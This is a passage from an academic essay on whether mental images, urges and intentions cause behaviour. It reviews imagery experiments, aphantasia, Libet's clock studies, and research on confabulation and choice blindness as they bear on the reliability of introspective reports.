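A better reply to Pylyshyn uses a task whose instructions don't mention scanning. People see a pattern of dots, which disappears, and then an arrow appears. They have to say whether it points to where a dot had been. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker, who introduced the task, found that people took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. Participants had correctly predicted this, but not that responses would also be slow at the shortest distance. Finke and Pinker took this failure as evidence against tacit knowledge.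 Pylyshyn answered that Finke and Pinker hadn't predicted the slow responses at the shortest distance either, and that these probably had a separate cause.

Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual Mental Imagery and Visual Perception*, had 36 people do the scanning task in three ways: from a mental image, with the dots still on the screen, and from the brief visual trace that remains after a quarter-second flash. Response times rose with distance at similar rates in all three. People who scanned quickly when they could see the dots also scanned quickly in their images. Tacit knowledge can explain this only if each person knows roughly how fast her own attention moves and imitates it. Pylyshyn did allow people to draw on skills of this kind, so the result doesn't refute him, but it makes his explanation less simple than it first appeared. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit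 knowledge doesn't fully explain the findings. Pylyshyn admitted that "in my heart of hearts" he didn't believe imagery was just like other reasoning, but he thought nobody had yet managed to say how it differed.

### Could response times ever settle it?

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978), John Anderson argued that behavioural evidence alone could not settle the dispute. He pointed out that a representation makes no predictions until someone specifies the processes that use it. One model of the island might combine a picture with a process that moves across it at a steady speed. Another might combine statements such as "the well is 6 cm east of the hut" with a process that takes longer to handle larger numbers. Both would predict Kosslyn's results. Anderson argued that wide classes of representation can yield the same predictions in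 this way, and that without decisive physiological evidence nobody could establish whether an image is like a picture or like a description.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion, and that differences in representation can change performance in important ways. He had a point, because a model in which the process takes longer to cross a greater distance explains the straight line, whereas the model that uses statements needs an extra assumption to produce it. This is a reason to prefer the first model, but it doesn't rule out the second.

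Anderson's argument is compatible with the claim that imagery has effects. In both models of the island, the answers depend on an inner state that contains information about where things are. If someone had learned the map with the well in the wrong place, she would answer differently, whether she had stored a picture or a list. Pylyshyn's view has the same consequence, since a simulation based on tacit knowledge is also an inner process that affects when people press the button. Like Skinner, he denied that people inspect an inner picture, but he did not need to deny that what they imagine affects what they do.

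### Interfering with the visual cortex

The first areas of the brain's surface to receive signals from the eyes, including Area 17, are laid out like a map, so nearby points in the visual field activate nearby cells. If people used this map to form images, as Kosslyn thought, their images would be at least partly like pictures. He and his colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to picture objects at different sizes. Small images activated the part of Area 17 that responds to small objects in the centre of view, and large images activated the parts that respond to large ones.

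Brain activity during imagery could still be a byproduct, a possibility Kosslyn discussed in *Mental Images and the Brain* (Kosslyn, 2005) under the heading "Epiphenomenal activation?" He gave three reasons to think it wasn't. One was that people with less blood flow in Area 17 during an imagery task tended to take longer to answer (a correlation of -0.65). Another was the case of a patient who had one occipital lobe surgically removed. Each lobe deals mainly with one side of the visual field, and after the operation her mental images were about half as wide as before but just as tall.

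The third reason comes from an experiment that interfered with Area 17 directly. In *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999) applied repeated magnetic pulses to the back of volunteers' heads, which temporarily disrupted the cells underneath. The volunteers then pictured sets of stripes and compared them, for example by length. They did worse than after sham stimulation, and the drop was similar when they compared stripes they could see.

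This experiment is much closer to pushing the barometer's needle by hand than anything Skinner did with pigeons. The sham condition deals with the worry that people did badly just because they expected to. But magnetic pulses spread, and may have disturbed a neighbouring area that people need for comparing stripes. There is also evidence that people can form at least some images without Area 17. Several laboratories found no extra activity there during imagery, and Kosslyn concluded that the area matters mainly for images with fine detail. Borst and Kosslyn mention a patient with brain damage who had trouble recognising objects but whose imagery was intact.

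A mental image can also change what someone sees next. In *binocular rivalry*, each eye receives a different pattern, such as green vertical stripes for one and red horizontal stripes for the other. People usually see only one pattern at a time, and the two alternate. In Pearson, Clifford and Tong's (2008) experiments, reported in *The functional impact of mental imagery on conscious perception*, people imagined one of the patterns and were then briefly shown both. They were more likely to see the one they had imagined. *Cortical depth profiles in primary visual cortex for illusory and imaginary experiences* notes that the effect is stronger when people imagine the pattern for longer and on trials where they imagine it more vividly.

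Tacit knowledge is a poor explanation of this result. Few people have any idea what binocular rivalry is like. And according to *Between-subject variability in the influence of mental imagery on conscious perception*, actually looking at one of the patterns beforehand usually has the opposite effect, because the visual system adapts to it. Someone who imitated the effects of an ordinary look at the stripes would therefore get the wrong answer. (A very faint pattern has the same effect as an imagined one.)

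People might simply report whichever pattern they had just imagined. To check for this, *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* included mock trials, in which the display really was a patchwork of both patterns. Someone who only wanted to please the experimenter would claim to see the imagined pattern there too. The paper also reports that imagery became stronger when a weak electric current made the visual cortex respond less readily. This fits other evidence that signals from higher areas often damp down activity in early visual areas, though it is surprising if imagery is simply perception running backwards.

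Mental images can take the place of external stimuli in learning. *Mental Imagery*, a 2015 review, describes people who became better at judging the distances between lines after repeatedly imagining one of the lines. It also reports that classical conditioning, the kind that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food, can work with an imagined stimulus instead of a real one. Behaviourists have particular reason to take these findings seriously, because the image functions as a stimulus.

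### People who picture nothing

Some people say they cannot form visual images at all. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this *aphantasia* in 2015, and recent estimates put it at roughly 1 to 4% of the population. Galton had found such people in 1880, many of them scientists, when he asked how vivid their mental images were. Aphantasics seem to offer a natural experiment, since anything they do as well as everyone else apparently doesn't need images.

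People who report having no mental images might have the same images as everyone else and describe them differently. One of Galton's scientists objected that calling his memory of a scene an image he could see was only a "figure of speech". Thomas thinks this man reasonably doubted that there are pictures in the mind, and wrongly concluded that he had no imagery. He suspects something similar of Watson, whom Skinner took to have had no visual imagery. Watson had earlier claimed that his imagery was vivid, and denied that images exist only when he adopted a theory that had no place for them.

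Researchers can use binocular rivalry to check aphantasics' reports. Imagining a pattern has little or no effect on what aphantasics see next, and *Why indecisive trials matter*, a 2025 paper on how to score the task, cites several studies in which the task distinguished them from other people. Their reports therefore correspond to a real difference in how their visual systems behave.

The difference also affects their emotions. In 2021 Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson had people sit in a dark room and read frightening stories, shown a phrase at a time on a screen. The researchers measured sweating by how well people's skin conducted electricity. Most people began to sweat slightly as the stories went on, but the aphantasics' skin hardly changed. Both groups reacted to frightening photographs, so the aphantasics were not simply harder to scare. Stories seem to frighten people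 partly through the images they form while reading.

Aphantasics do surprisingly well on other tasks. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to study photographs of rooms and then draw them from memory. Aphantasics drew fewer of the objects than other people did, but they placed them just as accurately and were less likely to add objects that weren't in the photographs. In a 2024 study of mental rotation, Lachlan Kay, Keogh and Pearson found that aphantasics were slower than other people but more accurate.

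The imagined turning in Shepard and Metzler's experiment may still have helped people solve the problem. Aphantasics may solve it in another way, perhaps by working out how many cubes lie between the bends. Or they may lack only one kind of imagery. Kosslyn describes a patient with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top of the brain, who could picture objects and faces but not directions, and another with damage to the temporal lobes who had the opposite difficulty. If aphantasics can't picture how things look but can still keep track of where things are, they would do well at rotation and at placing furniture, but badly at remembering what the furniture was.

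A third possibility is that aphantasics have images without being conscious of them. This would come closer than anything else to separating the representation from the experience. If aphantasics had ordinary visual representations and lacked only the experience, anything they could still do would need only the representation, while the things they couldn't do, such as being frightened by a story, might need the experience.

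Researchers disagree about whether this is so. In favour, Shuai Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 that when aphantasics tried to imagine a striped pattern, a computer program could identify the pattern from activity in their early visual cortex. But a program trained on the brain activity of people looking at the patterns could identify only the patterns that other people imagined, not those that aphantasics tried to imagine. Aphantasics' brains therefore seem to contain information about the stripes, though perhaps not in the visual form that imagery normally has. Some neuroscientists suspect that the problem is in the connections between visual areas and the frontal and parietal areas involved in attention.

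Evidence from binocular rivalry suggests the opposite. *Why indecisive trials matter* cites evidence that unconscious imagery can also bias what people see. In one experiment it cites, Eugene Kwok and colleagues asked ordinary people *not* to picture an object, and found the same bias even when people said they had succeeded. If unconscious imagery has this effect and aphantasics don't show it, they seem to have no such imagery, or only very weak imagery. But the people in Kwok's experiment may have had a fleeting image and failed to report it. *Unconscious mental imagery* explains that this is hard to resolve because researchers must show both that someone is unaware of her image and that it still affects her as a conscious image would, and few kinds of behaviour are suitable for testing this.

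The evidence that visual representations affect behaviour is therefore good, and it doesn't depend on whether they are like pictures. There is much less evidence that the experience itself affects behaviour. Even a perfect case of unconscious imagery would not persuade an epiphenomenalist, who could still attribute the sweating to a difference in the brain. Finding that people sweat only when the image is conscious would still be an important discovery for psychologists.

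### Libet's clock

People who explain their actions cite intentions at least as often as images. The woman might say she took the umbrella because she decided to. The best-known evidence against such explanations comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In the early 1980s, he asked people to flick a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

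On average, the build-up of brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active. People reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, so the build-up began about 350 milliseconds before the urge. Many readers concluded that the brain had started the movement before the person felt any wish to make it. Libet thought that people might still have time to veto the movement. John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues later found brain activity linked to a choice several seconds in advance. They could predict whether people would choose a left or a right button about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

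The urge to move could still cause the movement even if a brain event comes before it. The readiness potential might cause the urge, and the urge might then cause the movement. To conclude that the urge does nothing, we have to assume that the readiness potential is already a commitment to move, which would leave the urge with nothing to contribute.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene gave a reason to doubt this assumption. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. They proposed that someone with a weak, steady inclination to move, and no reason to move at any particular moment, moves when the drift happens to push the activity over a threshold. The readiness potential is so faint that researchers have to average many recordings, lined up by the moment of movement. Every recording in the average therefore ends with the activity reaching the threshold.

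For example, if someone finds fifty occasions when a company's wandering share price first reached $100 and averages the charts for the preceding weeks, the average will climb smoothly towards $100, even if nothing had settled weeks earlier that the price would get there. On most of the other days when the price stood at $95, it fell back without reaching $100.

A computer model built on this idea reproduced both the shape of the readiness potential and how long people waited before moving. Schurger and colleagues also tested the idea in an experiment where an occasional click told people to move at once. If brain activity drifts, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and people should then respond faster. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up resembling the start of a readiness potential, although the clicks came at random, so nobody could have been preparing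 for them.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, around the time that people report the urge or slightly later. Libet's figures therefore don't show that the urge comes too late to cause the movement. They don't show that it does cause it either, since crossing the threshold might produce the urge and the movement separately. Libet's task is also an odd basis for conclusions about decisions in general, because he asked people to move for no reason. In a 2019 study by Uri Maoz and colleagues, people chose which of two charities would receive money. The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to the outcome, but was largely absent when it did.

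### Feeling responsible for someone else's movement

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that they willed an action when a thought about it comes just beforehand and nothing else seems to explain it. In 1999 he and Thalia Wheatley tested this by pairing each participant with someone working for the experimenters. The two rested their hands on the same small board and used it to move a cursor around a screen full of small pictures. About every 30 seconds they had to stop the cursor, and then each rated how much they had intended that stop. Both wore headphones. The participant heard occasional words, including the names of objects on the screen, and the other person sometimes received instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan.

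When participants heard "swan" a few seconds before another person forced a stop on the swan, they rated their intention at around 60 out of 100. When they heard it half a minute before, or just afterwards, their ratings were closer to 45. Having the thought shortly before the stop made them feel more responsible for another person's action.

These ratings are a clear case of reports that are grounded but not faithful. They depended on a thought that the participants really had, but the thought did not stop the cursor, because the experimenters had arranged things so that it couldn't. Psychologists can also make people see movement in a row of lights that flash one after another, but this doesn't show that people never see real movement. The study shows that people can feel responsible for an action they didn't cause, and makes it plausible that they rely on timing to judge whether they caused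 it. It does not measure how often the feeling is wrong when nobody has interfered.

Wegner later compared the feeling of will to a ship's compass, which indicates the ship's direction but doesn't steer it. But a compass, like Huxley's whistle, has effects, since the helmsman looks at it. If people use the feeling of having done something to decide whether to apologise, take credit or try again, the feeling affects what they do next, even if it had no part in what they just did.

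### Plans for later

People act on an intention to flick the wrist almost at once, but many intentions have to last for days, and experimenters can assign these longer-lasting intentions at random. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "if I am in situation X, I will do Y". For example, "If the sky is grey when I get to the door, I will pick up the umbrella" is an implementation intention, whereas "I must remember my umbrella" is only a goal.

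In a 2002 study by Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran, 91% of students who wrote down when and where they would exercise in the following week reported having done it, compared with 35% of those who only read motivational material and 38% of those who did neither. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found a medium-to-large average effect on whether people achieved their goals.

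This is better evidence about intentions than Libet's, because the experimenters changed the intention and watched what happened to the behaviour. The pill problem comes up here too, since writing a plan for an experimenter might work as a reminder, or as a promise that people are embarrassed to break. The students who read the motivating material help to rule out the idea that any attention from a researcher would have the same effect, but they had not promised anything, so they don't rule out the effect of a promise. Some studies also measured behaviour directly rather than asking about it. A plan that names a particular cue also makes people quicker to notice that cue, which a general sense of obligation would hardly explain.

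The plan also has to work when nobody is thinking about it. A student who decides on Monday to go running on Thursday at five will spend most of the week thinking about other things. When Thursday comes, the time or the sight of her shoes may be enough to get her started. Gollwitzer explains that forming the plan lets the cue trigger the action almost automatically. The intention must last from Monday to Thursday as a stored state, and she need not feel any urge at five o'clock. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that intentions affect actions, but they provide little evidence about whether the *feeling* of intending does. At most, she may have had to make the plan consciously on Monday in order to store it.

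### What the clock readings depend on

Libet could not observe urges, so he relied on people's reports of the spot's position. His figure of 200 milliseconds was useful only if those reports depended on when the urge occurred. Evidence about mental images also relies on reports. Researchers identify aphantasics by asking people what they can picture, and they know that an image was vivid on a particular trial only because someone said so. An experiment of this kind can show that an urge didn't move the wrist, but it can't also show that the urge didn't affect the report, because then there would be no reason to trust the reported time of the urge.

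An epiphenomenalist can answer, as Robinson does about pain, that the urge and the report share a cause. Libet's data neither exclude nor support this, since he only compared the times of the urge and the brain event and varied neither.

People's reports of when they decided to act also depend on what happens afterwards. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep a few hundredths of a second after people pressed a button. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided. They had apparently worked out the time of their decision partly from when the action seemed to happen. The urge may still have contributed to their answers, but it can't have been the only influence.

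## Can people say why they did what they did?

People may infer why they acted, much as Banks and Isham's participants inferred when they had decided. Checking whether an explanation is accurate requires independent knowledge of what caused the action, which people usually lack in everyday life. In an experiment, though, a psychologist can introduce one cause, confirm that it changed what people did, and then ask them why they did it.

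*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), makes the best-known case that people are bad at saying why they did what they did. It argues that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, choices and solutions to problems, and that their explanations come from somewhere else.

### Contents and processes

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about their own minds, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel, what they plan to do and countless facts about their past. They distinguished these mental *contents* from mental *processes*, the operations by which the mind gets from one thing to another. If you ask someone for his mother's maiden name, it comes to him at once, but he usually can't say how he found it. One acquaintance of theirs thought he could, because he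 had first remembered his uncle's surname, which was the same. But his uncle's surname is another content, and he hadn't explained how he remembered that.

Other psychologists had already suggested that people have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, but their evidence came from research on perception and memory. Nisbett and Wilson set out to provide evidence about more complicated behaviour. Someone who can't explain how he recalled a name will readily give a reason for taking a job. They proposed that he relies on a theory, usually one he shares with the people around him, about what generally causes such behaviour. If he says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people, he may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most disliked weren't there.

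Such theories are often right. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red is probably correct, but a passenger could have said the same. On this view, even a correct explanation is faithful but not grounded, like that of the woman who had forgotten the morning and worked out that she must have pictured rain.

The distinction between contents and processes is hard to maintain, however. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head can report the steps. Nisbett and Wilson would call these intermediate results, but they are much of what anyone would mean by how she got the answer. If everything a person can report counts as content, then by definition nobody can report a process. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes and had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute.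 This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but experiments can still test the narrower claim that people often misjudge what influenced them.

### Two cords and four pairs of stockings

The oldest experiment Nisbett and Wilson relied on was Norman Maier's, published in 1931. In a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension leads, two cords hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Maier asked people to tie the ends together, and whenever they succeeded, he told them to do it a different way. Most people missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

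Maier immediately asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also tried another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. Everyone who saw this hint before the moving cord said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

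People who said the idea had just dawned on them gave no explanation rather than a false one. Reports that credited the twirling weight are better evidence of error. They also fit the theory, since a weight on a cord seems like something that would make someone think of tying a weight to a cord. But the twirling weight might have helped people make use of the moving cord, even if it was useless by itself.

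In their most famous study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected it, almost everyone said no.

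Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat Smith and Miller's objection that people probably did not base their choice on position. Shoppers generally looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. Because the stockings were identical, she would end up with the last pair, and she could correctly say she chose it for its quality. Position would have affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her choice.

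This is plausible, but Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Some shoppers also chose the left-most pair, which nobody would have done if everyone had followed the rule strictly. And the objection supports only part of what shoppers said. A woman who said she chose on quality may have described her reasoning correctly. But if she would have rejected the same pair on the left of the table, its position affected her choice, and she was wrong to deny it. She left out a cause, which is a less serious mistake than inventing one.

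Newell and Shanks also complain that many tests of awareness are weak. They want experimenters to ask about the information people used, ask as soon as possible, give people the same cues they had when they decided, and prevent embarrassment from affecting the answers. Nisbett and Wilson themselves admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study. On this view, introspection is about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process, and it differs from reasoning about a decision or remembering it afterwards. This defends introspection by narrowing what it is supposed to reveal. But someone who asks a shopper why she chose those stockings usually wants to know the causes, whatever method she uses to find them.

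People also cite causes that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Students found the scene equally moving with or without it, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Adair and Spinner (1981) argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not withstand an analysis of *demand characteristics*, the cues that tell participants what the experimenter seems to expect. For example, asking a student how a graphic passage affected her suggests that it did.

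Experimenters can be wrong about causes too. Nisbett and Wilson reported that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and that their own predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some of their evidence came from a 1970 experiment in which Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a dummy pill and told them it would make them alert. The insomniacs reported getting to sleep 28% faster, supposedly because they blamed the pill rather than their worries for their restlessness. They said they had slept better because an exam had gone well, or because a problem with a girlfriend was nearly over, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill. Kellogg and Baron found the opposite effect when they repeated the experiment in 1975, so the insomniacs may have been right that the pill wasn't the reason.

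### Guessing from outside

If people explain themselves with shared theories, a stranger with the same theories should be able to explain their behaviour just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The files differed in whether they said the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The women rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and then said how each of these five factors had influenced each rating.

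Other people, the observers, never saw a file. They answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the actual effect of each factor by comparing the average ratings of readers with and without it. They then worked out how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' guesses and the actual effects. In this table of correlations, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

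| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers were as accurate as the readers about intelligence (0.98) and as inaccurate about the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This tests for *privileged access*, which is having information about one's own states that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks.

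The test is a good one, but this experiment was a poor way to apply it because each correlation was based on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few pairs, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.94 and 0.79. The data therefore can't show that the readers' accuracy on everything except intelligence was "literally nil", as Nisbett and Wilson claimed.

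Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and every reader reports her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect are both zero. An observer who guesses that spilled coffee makes no difference will seem as accurate as the readers, even though he is wrong about every one of them. Smith and Miller reanalysed the experiment and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

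They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made it impossible for their subjects to know them. The effect of the coffee is a difference between two groups, but each woman read only one file. To know how much the coffee mattered to her, she would have to know how she would have rated the applicant without it. This is a good excuse for a wrong answer, but anyone who says "I liked her less because she spilled the coffee" is still making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, whether or not she can check it.

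Adair and Spinner thought that comparing subjects with observers confounded the test. One difficulty is that an observer who imagines a clumsy applicant may draw on her own experience of reacting to clumsy people. Her agreement with the subjects therefore doesn't show that neither she nor they introspected.

Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people did better than observers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made the comparison more carefully. People chose between rental homes or between films, then described how they had weighed features such as size or plot. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and could earn money for accurately describing how that person had made them. The people who made the choices were still more accurate. This is good evidence of privileged access, at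 least for choices of this kind.

### A shovel for the chicken shed

The stocking study could not show that position had decided any particular shopper's choice. Psychologists have been able to identify the cause of a single act in *split-brain* patients. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point the person is looking at. After the operation, an experimenter can therefore show a picture to the right hemisphere without it reaching the left, which controls speech.

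In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient called P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. Asked to point to pictures that went with what he had seen, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so he explained the shovel using the claw. In a similar test, an experimenter flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up to leave and explained he was going to get a Coke.

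These explanations are examples of *confabulation*, in which someone gives a false account of their own states or reasons without realising they are making it up. P.S. could have said that he didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel, but he immediately gave a sensible reason that would not have made a stranger suspicious.

This evidence comes from very few people, and epilepsy may have changed their brains long before the surgery. Surgeons had also cut the main route by which P.S.'s speaking hemisphere might have learned about the snow, so the speaking part of an intact brain may have information that his lacked. The separation also isn't always as complete as the classic experiments suggest. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared on either side of their visual field. The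 split-brain cases therefore don't show how often healthy people confabulate, but they do show that a person can produce a convincing explanation without noticing that they lack the information needed for a correct one.

### Defending the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to look for the same thing in healthy people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

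People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included swaps that people identified afterwards, including after hearing how the trick worked. People were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked quite different, but they did better when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

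Many of the reasons people gave could have applied to either face. Some applied only to the face they were now holding, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others applied only to the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Of the people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would have noticed such a trick.

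If someone chose a blonde woman's face and then says they chose it for her dark hair, the explanation is plainly unfaithful, and we can tell without comparing averages across groups. Some people may have changed their minds when they saw the other face and given their real reasons for liking it. But they would still have been wrong to say those were their reasons for choosing a few seconds earlier.

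Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people confabulate even when they explain choices they really made. The similarity between these explanations and the ones people give for choices they didn't make doesn't establish this, because a confabulated explanation can resemble an accurate one.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 students to test whether people would do better with help. Each student again had three swapped photographs. After two of the swaps, the experimenter only asked why the student had chosen that face. After the other, she left the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes. She asked what the student had looked at first and what had happened just before the decision, but never asked why. The student turned the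 photograph over only after the interview.

Students detected about 80% of the swaps after an interview, but only 33% without one. The 33% is close to the 36% Johansson and colleagues had found when people could take their time, so the experiment also confirms the original result. But the interviewer knew which photographs she had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered having someone else conduct the interviews but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original procedure. They argued that the interviewer couldn't have given anything away because she never described the face.

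Spending half an hour recalling a face, as the interviewed students did, would help almost anyone recognise that a different one was wrong. The students who had no interview were looking at the wrong face from the start of their explanations. The result shows that people can retrieve a good memory of *what* they chose, but not that their accounts of *how* they chose it were correct. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), a paper on training people to introspect, notes that more accurate reports may come from better inference rather than better access. To rule out better inference, Petitmengin and colleagues would have needed to check the students' accounts against independent evidence of how they had decided.

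People might also notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with participants had ruled out the possibility that they were afraid to say something odd was going on. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for physical evidence. They asked 64 people to choose between pictures on a computer and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants had five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice, and the researchers measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

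Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues concluded that people often notice swaps and keep quiet, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or that the swap is part of the experiment. This seriously challenges the usual interpretation of choice blindness. However, a person's pupils might react to an unexpected picture before she realises what is wrong with it, or even if she never does. People may also find it easier to notice a swap on a screen, with five seconds to look, than one that a conjuror performs by hand.

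If someone knowingly defends the wrong face to avoid an awkward moment, she is being polite, not confabulating, so her explanation isn't evidence that she can't remember her choice. But anyone who took its fluency as a sign that she was giving her real reasons would still be wrong.

### Wrong about the cause

The criticisms show that Nisbett and Wilson did not establish that people have no access to their mental processes, and the later comparisons with observers are evidence that people have some. But Maier's subjects, P.S. and at least some of the people holding the wrong photograph gave false explanations that they seem to have believed. People can therefore be confidently wrong about why they acted, and a fluent explanation is no evidence that they have access to the real cause.

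The thoughts and feelings people mention may still affect what they do. Nisbett and Wilson mostly varied things outside people, such as the position of some stockings or the contents of a file. To find out whether a shopper's opinion of the stockings affected her choice, they would have had to change her opinion and leave the stockings where they were. They showed that shoppers overlooked one cause, but an action can have several. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

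Their own explanations also rely on inner causes. In one study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked him, and most found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said that these things had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the students had it backwards, and that disliking the teacher had made them find his accent irritating. If so, the dislike they reported was real and did affect their judgement, and they were wrong only about what it affected. (Strictly, the experiment varied the teacher's manner and not the dislike, so his manner might have produced the dislike and the irritation separately.)

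Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson denied that picturing monkeys was the process by which the professor solved the problem, but they allowed that it might have helped him with the final steps. When P.S. wrongly explained why he had pointed to the shovel, the actual cause was still inside him, because his right hemisphere had seen the snow. The man who snapped at his friend and blamed his anger might also be wrong about the reason. But Skinner would need different evidence to show that the anger had no effect, since someone can explain an action badly and still mention one of its causes.

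A false explanation may affect what people do later. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of research on consciousness, describes experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a survey about moral questions. The switch changed the participants' attitudes, and the change lasted. Someone who defends an opinion she never held may come to hold it, and may later be right to give it as a reason for how she voted.

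## When is an introspective report good evidence?

Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people why they had done something. Someone who can't answer that may still be able to say what she was thinking a moment ago. But reports of this simpler kind led early psychologists to lose confidence in introspection.

Psychologists at Würzburg and Cornell disagreed about whether people can think without images, including faint images of sounds and bodily movements. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Oswald Külpe's students at Würzburg asked observers to compare two weights or judge a difficult aphorism, then describe what had gone through their minds. The observers often reported thoughts without any image. At Cornell, Titchener's observers looked for such thoughts and found images instead, many of them faint impressions of movement. Titchener accused the Würzburg observers of the *stimulus error*,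 describing what they were thinking about rather than the experience of thinking it. Wundt also attacked the Würzburg results, though Thomas notes that he had different reasons. He doubted that anyone could concentrate on a hard problem and observe themselves doing so.

Some psychologists went further than Külpe's students and claimed that a "pure thought", without any sensation or image, can start a voluntary action, as Angell describes in *Imageless Thought*. If so, the woman might have taken her umbrella because she thought of rain without picturing it.

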